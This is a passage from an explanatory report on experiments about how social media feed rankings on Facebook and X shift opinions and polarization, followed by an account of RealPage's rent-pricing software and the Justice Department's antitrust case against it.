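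Few people outside Meta know what most of the 63 changes did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, using a leaked memo that Jackson had helped write for the congressional committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. One reduced a post's distribution in proportion to the confidence of Meta's software that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 40% likely to break the rules lost 40% of its reach. Another demoted posts containing phrases associated with claims of voter fraud. Meta dropped that one on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment ended, and brought it back after the attack.

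Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results. They replied that they had always presented the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested, and that their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their reply is more convincing about attitudes than about exposure. Many participants had answered the attitude questions by early November, before several weeks of emergency ranking could have influenced them, and Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the usual feed would have polarised anyone. But readers who took the study as a verdict on Facebook's ordinary algorithm read too much into it, because for part of the time it compared a chronological feed with one that Meta had deliberately made less inflammatory.

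### X in the summer of 2023

Researchers could experiment with X's feed without depending on the company, because X let users choose between two tabs. The "For you" tab showed a ranked feed that included posts from accounts the user did not follow. The "Following" tab showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment by paying people to use one tab or the other.

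The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who completed a first survey in July 2023, 4,965 also completed the final one, on average seven weeks later. Before the experiment, 76% used the default ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds, regardless of their previous feed, and paid $2.50 to those who used the assigned feed and completed the final survey. About 85% said they had used it always or most of the time.

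This produced four groups. The table gives their answers at the end, in per cent.

| | Chronological, stayed | Chronological, moved to ranked | Ranked, stayed | Ranked, moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

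The first row is an average score based on how many of each participant's top issues were ones Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other rows are shares of participants. The second row concerns the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the third concerns the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The effect of switching the algorithm on is the difference between the first two columns. It was 4.7 percentage points for policy priorities (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7), 5.5 for the Trump investigations (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 for Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0). Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, so these intervals are wide and the true effects could be anywhere from slight to substantial. With so many survey questions, a few might show a difference by chance. Gauthier and colleagues therefore combined all the questions about policy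 and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21).

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The last two columns differ by a point or less in every row, and the combined index moved by a statistically insignificant 0.02 standard deviations. This comparison included the 3,759 participants who had started on the ranked feed, three times as many as in the other comparison, so a small sample cannot explain the result.

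Neither switch significantly changed a combined measure of party identification and affective polarization. The result for affective polarization matches that of the Meta experiment, even among X users who had just moved onto a ranked feed. Seven weeks may be too short to change how people feel about the parties. The X experiment supports the claim that X's feed moved opinions to the right, but not the more common claim that it made Americans dislike each other more.

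The shift in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably, but the pattern is plausible because people are easier to persuade of something they already partly believe.

### How a temporary feed could have a lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the accounts that people follow. Several hundred participants agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each tab. News organisations wrote 26.7% of posts in the chronological tab and 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists wrote 21.5% and 27.3%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological tab to 17.1% of the ranked one, and liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%, though liberal posts were much more common in both. The average post had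 13,212 likes in the ranked tab and 2,781 in the chronological one.

Users then followed some of the accounts the feed had shown them. Those who had moved onto the ranked feed were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who had stayed off it (0.5 to 7.0). They also followed more political activists, and all of that increase came from conservative activists. Exposure alone cannot explain this, because the ranked feed raised liberal activists' share of posts by about as much as conservative activists' (3.1 and 2.8 points). Either the conservative activists were better at winning followers or these users were more willing to follow them.

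People who leave a ranked feed still see posts from the accounts they followed while using it. The extension recorded both tabs, so it showed what people who had switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks would have seen if they had switched back. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in their chronological tabs than in those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed (2.6 to 15.5). People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. They kept seeing posts from accounts they had followed earlier, and their opinions did not change.

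The researchers inferred this persistence from seeing new accounts accumulate in one group and old accounts remain in another. They did not put anyone on the ranked feed and then take them off it. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, acknowledged in T-invariant's *Social Networks* that they do not know how long the effect lasts. T-invariant called the shift irreversible in the interview's headline, which goes well beyond what a seven-week experiment can establish.

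### Whether this reconciles the two studies

If this explanation is right, it could also account for the Meta result. Facebook had ranked its feed for years before 2020, so participants already had friends, pages and groups they had gathered under ranking. Guess and colleagues removed the ranking but kept these connections in place. Their experiment corresponds to the right-hand half of the table, where Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect. Finding no effect from switching ranking off is therefore compatible with ranking having had a real effect when it was introduced, years before the experiment.

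After seven weeks, the levels in the table were similar for people who had switched to the ranked feed and people who had used it all along: 42.5 against 43.3 on policy priorities, and 40.9 against 41.0 on Zelensky. This would also fit the explanation that the feed shifts people's views within weeks and that long-standing users had already shifted.

Neither that comparison nor the contrast between switching on and switching off was randomised. The experiment assigned people a feed at random, but they had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Those who started on the chronological feed had opted out of the default. They were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they could not adjust for traits they had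 not measured, such as a desire to control what one reads. People who avoided a ranked feed on principle may react to it more strongly than people who never thought about the setting, and the asymmetry would then reflect a difference between two kinds of people. This problem does not affect the estimate for switching on, which compares randomly assigned people who all started on the chronological feed, but that estimate applies only to the quarter of users who had opted out.

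Another difficulty is that switching off the ranked feed on X did change what people saw, including many more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but their attitudes did not change. The explanation works only if the accounts people choose to follow are their main influence and the rest of the feed has little effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this, but their evidence on what participants saw at the end comes from only 599 people. Moving the same users onto the ranked feed and later off it would be a much better test. An experiment on Facebook would need to start with people who have never had a ranked feed, and such people must be hard to find.

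### Engagement prediction or the owner's wishes

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, before the experiment, and endorsed Trump about a year after it. The feed may have moved people to the right because Musk wanted it to, which would mean there was no goal divergence. Alternatively, the shift in opinion may have been a by-product of ranking posts by predicted engagement, if conservative posts happened to be engaging.

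The company published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, a few months before the experiment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the algorithm as a standard engagement prediction system. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* discusses a formula that weighted a predicted like half as much as a predicted retweet, a predicted reply 27 times as much as a retweet, and a reply that the post's author would respond to 75 times as much. The formula weighted replies heavily, as Facebook's 2018 formula did comments, and had no term for politics. But the company did not release the trained models or the data behind them, so it is impossible to tell from the code whether the models favoured one side.

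There is also some evidence that Musk, the platform's owner, interfered with its ranking. In February 2023, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported that he had ordered changes after his post about the Super Bowl did worse than President Biden's. Engineers exempted his posts from certain filters and boosted them by a factor of 1,000, according to the summary in The Star's *Elon Musk forced algorithm change to help boost his tweets, Platformer says* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Musk called the article "bogus". Even if Platformer was right, boosting Musk's own posts did not necessarily favour a political party.

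Twitter's feed leaned the same way before the owner bought the company, which is the best evidence that his wishes are not the whole explanation. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Twitter employees, compared these users with a sample of everyone else between April and August 2020. It measured the share of each group that saw at least one post by a given party's legislators. Amplification of 0% means the party reached the same share of users in both groups, and 100% means it reached twice the share in the ranked group.

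In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to what many people believed at the time.

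Although the 2020 data showed a rightward tilt at the party level, individual right-wing politicians had no detectable advantage over individual left-wing ones. Both findings can be true because a party's reach depends on how much its members' audiences overlap. In a simple example, two parties have two politicians each. On the chronological feed, each politician reaches 100 people, with no overlap, so each party reaches 200. Ranking doubles each politician's audience to 200. If one party's two audiences remain separate, the party now reaches 400 people, an amplification of 100%. If the other party's audiences share 100 people, it reaches only 300, an amplification of 50%. The rightward tilt may therefore reflect how much conservative politicians' audiences overlapped, and does not necessarily mean that the ranking scored conservative posts more highly. Huszár and colleagues did not identify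 the cause.

A company that wanted to help the right would probably not have let its own staff publish these results, so engagement-based ranking seems able to produce a rightward tilt that nobody intended. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also reads the 2023 result as a possible by-product of competition for attention. Zhuravskaya sees some indirect signs that right-wing content holds users' attention better, such as their failure to follow the left-wing activists whom the feed also promoted. She says the experiment cannot distinguish this from deliberate intervention, because that would require internal logs or records of management decisions.

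The 2020 figure counts the people whom legislators reached and the 2023 figure counts posts in a feed, so comparing them does not show how much of the 2023 tilt predated Musk's takeover or whether it grew under him. Neither figure is much evidence about the feed since 2023. Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, found with a colleague that views of Musk's posts jumped by 138% after he endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, far more than for other prominent accounts. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility relative to progressive ones. A change to the ranking could explain this, but so could public interest in the endorsement, which came on the day a gunman tried to kill Trump.

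The rightward tilt probably began as a side effect of ranking for engagement, but it is much less clear that it was still unwanted by 2023. Twitter's own researchers had published evidence of the tilt in 2021, and whoever ran the platform afterwards could have read it and changed the ranking objective. Gauthier and colleagues were the first to show that the feed also changed users' opinions.

### Why neither study measures votes

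American ballots are secret, so researchers can ask people how they voted but cannot check the answers. Guess and colleagues collected self-reported turnout, and Cunningham notes that they chose their sample size to detect a shift of 1.5 percentage points in vote choice. They might well have missed a one-point shift, which could decide a close election. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment more than a year before the next presidential election, so they had no vote to ask about. The closest outcome they measured was party identification, which did not change. People can come to care more about immigration without changing which party they vote for.

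About 21% of American adults say they use X, according to a survey cited by the philosopher Belén Laspra in Science Media Centre Spain's article. If the feed had shifted opinion among all of them by the 5.5 points found for the Trump investigations, the change across the adult population would be about 1.2 points. The real figure is probably lower, because the participants were active users and Democrats barely responded. It would also be a change in opinion about the investigations, and only some of that change would affect how people vote.

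In the experiment that came closest to measuring an effect on votes, researchers paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. This reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes friends, groups and advertisements as well as the ranking, so even a clear result would not have shown which of them mattered.

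## Experiments that gave feeds a different objective

Switching users to a chronological feed removes algorithmic ranking altogether, so comparing the two feeds cannot show whether ranking for engagement in particular causes harm. Testing that requires keeping the ranking but changing its objective. Several research groups have done this or simulated it, usually with browser extensions that collect or rearrange posts without the platform's help.

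### What people engage with and what they ask for

Platforms treat engagement as a sign that people want to see a post. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues checked this by asking users. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each of 806 American users and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users read both sets, mixed in random order, rated the emotions in each tweet, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

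The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to political opponents (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). These feelings were immediate reactions to single tweets and may not have lasted.

Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people wanted to see in general, but a poor one for political tweets.

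Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead of engagement. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the feed kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include four attacks on Republicans, which she wants more of, and four on Democrats, which she does not. Ranking by her answers reduces the hostile tweets from eight to four, all of them attacks on Republicans. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and its effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from that of the engagement feed.

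This may be partly because the pool of tweets was small and Twitter had chosen half of them for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and like-minded content did not increase. This rule had a large effect because a three-point scale produces many ties.

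Asking people about one tweet at a time may also encourage a one-sided feed, because they can't ask for balance. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that participants considered the diversity and balance of a feed as a whole. They also distinguished clearly between posts that draw engagement and posts an ideal feed would put first.

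### Replies to posts that people dislike

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with people's values rather than with their opinions of individual posts. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. They estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

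The researchers measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when they are in opposite orders and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.30 between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between users' values and those in the posts the ranking promoted. People chose accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking favoured posts that slightly conflicted with them. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study Republicans had a small positive correlation.

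Replies may explain the mismatch. Users of both parties mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of recorded actions, but Epstein and colleagues note that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like (accounts of the published code differ on the multiple). At that weight, if all other actions were likes, replies would contribute about two-thirds of the score.

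The evidence for this explanation is thin. The data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies, and the study was observational. Stanford's summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes beyond the data when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with, since the likes and reposts do not show this.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely accepted the explanation. In August 2026 he wrote that predicted replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke angry responses, and that the company had known this. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said X had multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for friends' posts the month before, and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. The figure for the fall is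 his own. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that in July he had announced "a small tweak" to show people more posts from accounts that follow each other. If Bier is right, one change of weights fixed much of the fault in the feed's objective.

Another remedy is to let people state their values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much each value counts. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that matched their values, and these feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", the same side effect Milli and colleagues found when they ranked tweets by users' answers.

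### Hiding hostile posts from X users

None of these studies shows that a different ranking changes how people feel after they close the site. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. For ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X with an extension that could rearrange the ranked feed but left it unchanged for the first three days.

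A language model checked the text of each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Two experiments targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed the same. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

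On the 100-degree scale, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is unlikely to explain both results, because the two experiments used different people and each shifted feelings in the direction the researchers had predicted.

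Surprisingly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% cut, though the intervals are wide enough for the true effects to differ a good deal. The added posts also all took the reader's side, which may have made them more persuasive than the mix of posts hidden from the other group. Participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension hid hostile posts and more when it added them, but these differences were gone by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

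In the Meta experiment, by contrast, a chronological feed nearly halved uncivil posts without changing affective polarization. The two results may not conflict, because the amounts of hostile material were very different. Uncivil posts made up about 3% of Facebook's ranked feed, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded X users whose feeds were less than 5% political. The studies also defined hostility differently, so the comparison is only rough.

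The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, regardless of why they appear in the feed. It is weaker evidence that the engagement objective put them there. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. Ranking for engagement could therefore increase hostility simply by showing people more political posts.

### Ranking for agreement across party lines

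A feed can promote posts that both sides approve of instead of demoting hostile ones, an approach called bridging. Suppose Democrats rate one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans rate it 1, while both rate another post 3. Both posts average 3, but a bridging score that takes the lower of the two ratings gives the first post 1 and the second 3. X uses the same basic idea in Community Notes, the corrections that users write for other people's posts.

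In a small test described in University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Jason Burton and colleagues showed 1,000 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, three short posts on each of several topics. Ranking posts by approval from the reader's own side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs of any ranking tested. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. Yet participants rated the polarising feed as more "insightful", so a company that optimised for those ratings instead of clicks could end up with the same feed.

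In the largest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five new rankings or to a control group. They chose two rankings themselves and three through a competition.

The first ranking moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted the average Democrat and the average Republican would both value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets of varied political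 leanings. The table gives each ranking's effect compared with the control group, with polarization in standard deviations and use in minutes per day.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Facebook use | X use | Reddit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Promote constructive, demote toxic | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
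| Approval from both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| **All five together** | **−0.027** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Individually, only the ranking that demoted toxic posts and the one that added news had statistically significant effects on polarization. The ranking based on predicted approval from both parties is the purest form of bridging, and it had the smallest estimated effect. That may be due more to the language model that predicted the approval, which the team had not systematically validated, than to bridging itself. The experiment was also too small to tell the five rankings' effects apart.

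There was no significant change in well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for violence. Even the people who got extra news did not become better at telling real headlines from false ones. Participants became slightly more trusting of people in general, but their reported experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations.

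### How much weight the small effect can bear

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the long-term rise in American polarization, about 0.6 degrees a year, and conclude that their rankings reversed about two and a half years of that rise. The reversal is smaller when measured in standard deviations. Cunningham puts the rise at 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, so a reduction of 0.027 reverses only about one year of it.

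The figure of 1.5 degrees is also less certain than the result for the whole index, which includes questions about having friends in each party. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.0 to just above zero. The index result meets that threshold, but would not after a strict correction for the ten main outcomes the team had planned to test. Among participants who had not used X in the weeks before the rankings changed, the estimated reduction was only 0.015 and not significant, so X users may account for much of the effect.

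The result is also not directly comparable with that of Piccardi and colleagues, who measured only warmth towards the other party. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed because they felt slightly warmer towards the other and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was statistically significant on its own.

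The sample also has limits. The team screened more than 250,000 people to recruit participants quickly enough. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025, three to four months after their feeds changed. Dropout was about equal across the groups, which helps keep them comparable, but people who keep a browser extension for months may differ from other social media users.

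The effect is compatible with the Meta experiment, which could easily have missed a change of 0.027.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. Their extension did not work on phones, where most social media use happens, so many participants still saw the ordinary feed for much of the day. Less polarised users would probably share less polarising posts, which would affect their friends. Politicians and journalists would also have a reason to write differently. The experiment could not measure any of this, but the last point is plausible, given how parties and newspaper editors responded to changes in Facebook's ranking.

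Writers can also learn to satisfy a new measure without doing what it was meant to encourage, as Goodhart's law predicts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had a minor version of this problem before any writer had adapted. Its team dropped a program meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments. A platform that used the program would have rewarded padding. Some of the team are now building ranking software for the social network Bluesky, according to the project's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. Feeds that use this software could show how writers adapt, although the people who choose them may be those who need them least.

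### What a better objective would cost the company

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the changed feeds reduced time on Facebook by about 7% and on Reddit by about 11%, and increased time on X by about 11%. They describe these effects as small and sometimes positive. The effects are small in minutes because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. But Facebook probably wouldn't regard a lasting 7% loss as small. In 2020, Zuckerberg had resisted a wider fix if it meant a material loss of engagement, and these results suggest he had reason to expect one.

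On X, four of the five rankings increased the time people spent, and the team does not know why. Perhaps X's ranking was optimised for replies, which need not maximise time spent. The extension recorded only computer use, so people may also have spent less time on their phones. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, posting, likes or reposts when they hid hostile posts on X, but even sizeable changes could go undetected in a sample of that size. In their other experiment, the repost rate was 1.07% among people shown extra hostile posts and 0.52% in the control group, but this difference was not significant either.

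Companies could also make more use of what people say they want. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help keep users. Many platforms already do this, but their rankings still depend mostly on engagement, partly because survey answers are much rarer than clicks.

Adding news reduced polarization but worsened people's reported experience, perhaps because political news is unpleasant to read. Demoting toxic posts reduced polarization by about as much without significantly worsening user experience. With toxic posts demoted, people spent more time on X but less on Facebook and Reddit. Companies' excuses for keeping an engagement objective therefore have to be judged separately for each platform, and X's looks the weakest.

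## RealPage and the pricing of American rents

Landlords pay RealPage, a Texas company, for software to help them increase revenue, whereas a platform can plausibly claim that it never wanted hostile posts. If the software raised rents, tenants had reason to complain but the landlords did not. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that it helped landlords to compete less.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that RealPage's products recommended rents for about 4.2 million apartments in 2023. That is about a tenth of all rented homes in American metropolitan areas, but over 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 apartments.

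### How the software recommended a rent

RealPage has three pricing products. AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and the older YieldStar took data directly from the systems landlords use to manage leases and payments. Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought from its main competitor in 2017, relied on figures that landlords typed in. Most of the data AIRM and YieldStar collected was not available in landlords' advertisements. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), it included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and projections of future occupancy. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* also lists discounts and the rent tenants paid after them.

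Three models in AIRM turned such data into predictions. One estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment in a particular building. The other two estimated how likely a current tenant was to renew, one before the landlord approved a new rent and one after. The software combined these predictions with other inputs to estimate the building's supply and demand. It then set a target number of leases for each floor plan (apartments of the same layout) and recommended a rent.

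RealPage has not published the exact calculation, but it has said that it uses pooled rent data to estimate how sharply demand falls as the price rises. That estimate determines how much vacancy a landlord should accept. As with the hotel's last room on a Saturday, a higher price can be worth a lower chance of finding a taker. A program that maximises revenue may therefore leave some apartments empty, where a manager following the old rule of keeping the building full would charge less. An empty apartment might also go to a better-paying tenant next week. But rent lost on an empty day cannot be recovered, as the landlords' association AAMD argues in *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, so the software also recommends lower rents when apartments stay empty.

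Landlords could refuse a recommendation, though managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of them. An "auto-accept" setting applied recommended rents without review. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) cites the Justice Department's allegation that AIRM users who refused a recommendation had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan.

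The Justice Department also objected to rules that overrode the models. The software calculated a price floor and ceiling from competitors' private data, and its recommendations could exceed the ceiling but not fall below the floor. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy. A cautious landlord might want protection against panicky discounts, but one-way limits would have no obvious purpose in a program that maximised only one building's revenue.

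### How rivals' data can raise rents

In a hypothetical neighbourhood, ten similar buildings have 100 apartments each, and every landlord charges $1,500 and lets 97. A landlord who alone raises the rent to $1,600 loses ten tenants to nearby buildings with vacancies. If all ten landlords raise the rent, each loses only two tenants, who leave the neighbourhood. A landlord who stays at $1,500 while the others raise their rents can gain only three more tenants, because the building is then full.

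| This landlord's rent | The other nine | Apartments let | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | 97 | $145,500 |
| $1,600 | $1,500 | 87 | $139,200 |
| $1,600 | $1,600 | 95 | $152,000 |
| $1,500 | $1,600 | 100 | $150,000 |

Each landlord would like to charge $1,600 if the others did, but one who sees only advertisements does not know what the others will charge next month. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that they will all raise their rents. If she raises hers, her expected revenue is 0.3 × $152,000 + 0.7 × $139,200 = $143,040. This is less than the $145,500 she would get if nobody raised rents, so she and her neighbours leave their rents unchanged.

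Now suppose all ten subscribe to the same program. It has data on everyone's renewal offers and vacancies, and managers usually accept its recommendations, so the chance that the other nine will also raise their rents rises to about 90%. The expected revenue from charging $1,600 is then $150,720. All ten accept the program's recommendation of $1,600 without having spoken to each other, and none of them would gain by going back to $1,500.

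The same data could lower rents. If they showed that neighbouring landlords had many empty apartments and were offering discounts, a program working for one landlord would recommend a cut. The alleged price floor matters because it would have blocked some of these cuts without limiting increases.

A program could also recommend the rents that maximise the landlords' combined profit, even when one of them would earn more by undercutting the rest. That would work only if landlords mostly followed the recommendations, so auto-accept and the extra work of rejecting a recommendation would matter more.

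### The Justice Department's case and the defence

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and in January 2025 the department and ten states added six large landlords as defendants. The department alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage's software and to use the software to align their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, where its share was about 80%.

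The best evidence of intent came from statements by RealPage and its customers. According to the Justice Department, a RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data could show where it "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day". A landlord praised the product for using other subscribers' private data and added, "That's classic price fixing". ProPublica reported that another landlord told RealPage it had begun raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. That increase is weak evidence that the software raised rents, because there is no comparison with similar buildings that did not use it.

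According to Holland & Knight's (2025) summary of the amended complaint, the department also alleged that landlords contacted competitors directly about rents and occupancy, attended RealPage user groups, and told each other whether they used auto-accept. If these allegations are true, some of the coordination might have happened without an algorithm.

RealPage called the allegations "baseless", and the landlords who settled did not admit wrongdoing. *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software* (Rico, 2025) reported that RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argued that the private data included rents "typically lower than advertised rents", and that using the data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The argument has some force, because a program that had only advertisements would overestimate what rivals were charging and might recommend higher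 rents as a result. His claim that rents were lower can be checked against data.

### Better forecasting or coordination

Calder-Wang and Kim used annual rents and occupancy for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They combined these data with their own records of which management companies had adopted pricing software and when. They compared adopters with non-adopters in the same area and the same quarter of the rent range, because adopters' buildings tended to be newer and more expensive.

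In 2009, during the recession, adopters of the software charged about 3.8% less than comparable non-adopters. Between 2014 and 2018, they charged roughly 2 to 3% more and had slightly more empty apartments. Weissman's claim of lower rents therefore holds for the recession but not for the recovery.

The recession result is good evidence that the software helped landlords react faster to falling demand, since coordinating landlords would have no reason to charge less than their neighbours. The later result is ambiguous, because in a boom a landlord with better forecasts raises rents sooner, and coordinating landlords also charge more.

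To separate the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim looked at how many buildings in a neighbourhood used the same program. If the software only improves forecasts, its spread should move adopters' rents and occupancy in the same direction. In a boom, for example, fewer nearby landlords would be slow to raise rents, so each adopter could charge more and still let more apartments. Coordination should raise rents and lower occupancy, and the data fit this pattern. When the share of a neighbourhood's apartments using YieldStar rose by 10 percentage points, YieldStar users' rents were about 0.4% higher and their occupancy was 0.4 points lower. For LRO the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. Neither program's spread had a significant effect on users of the other. However, a local rise in landlords' costs could produce the same pattern.

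Their third test was meant to account for costs. Using data from ten cities, they estimated that if one building's rent rises by 1%, demand for its apartments falls by about 3.3% on average, but that if rents rise by 1% at all the buildings in the data, demand falls by only 1.3%. Landlords who price as a group can therefore charge more. The researchers then inferred each building's costs twice, first assuming that its landlord priced independently and then assuming that users of the same program maximised their joint profits. Under the correct assumption, unexplained differences in cost should be unrelated to things that affect competition but not costs, such as the number of similar buildings nearby.

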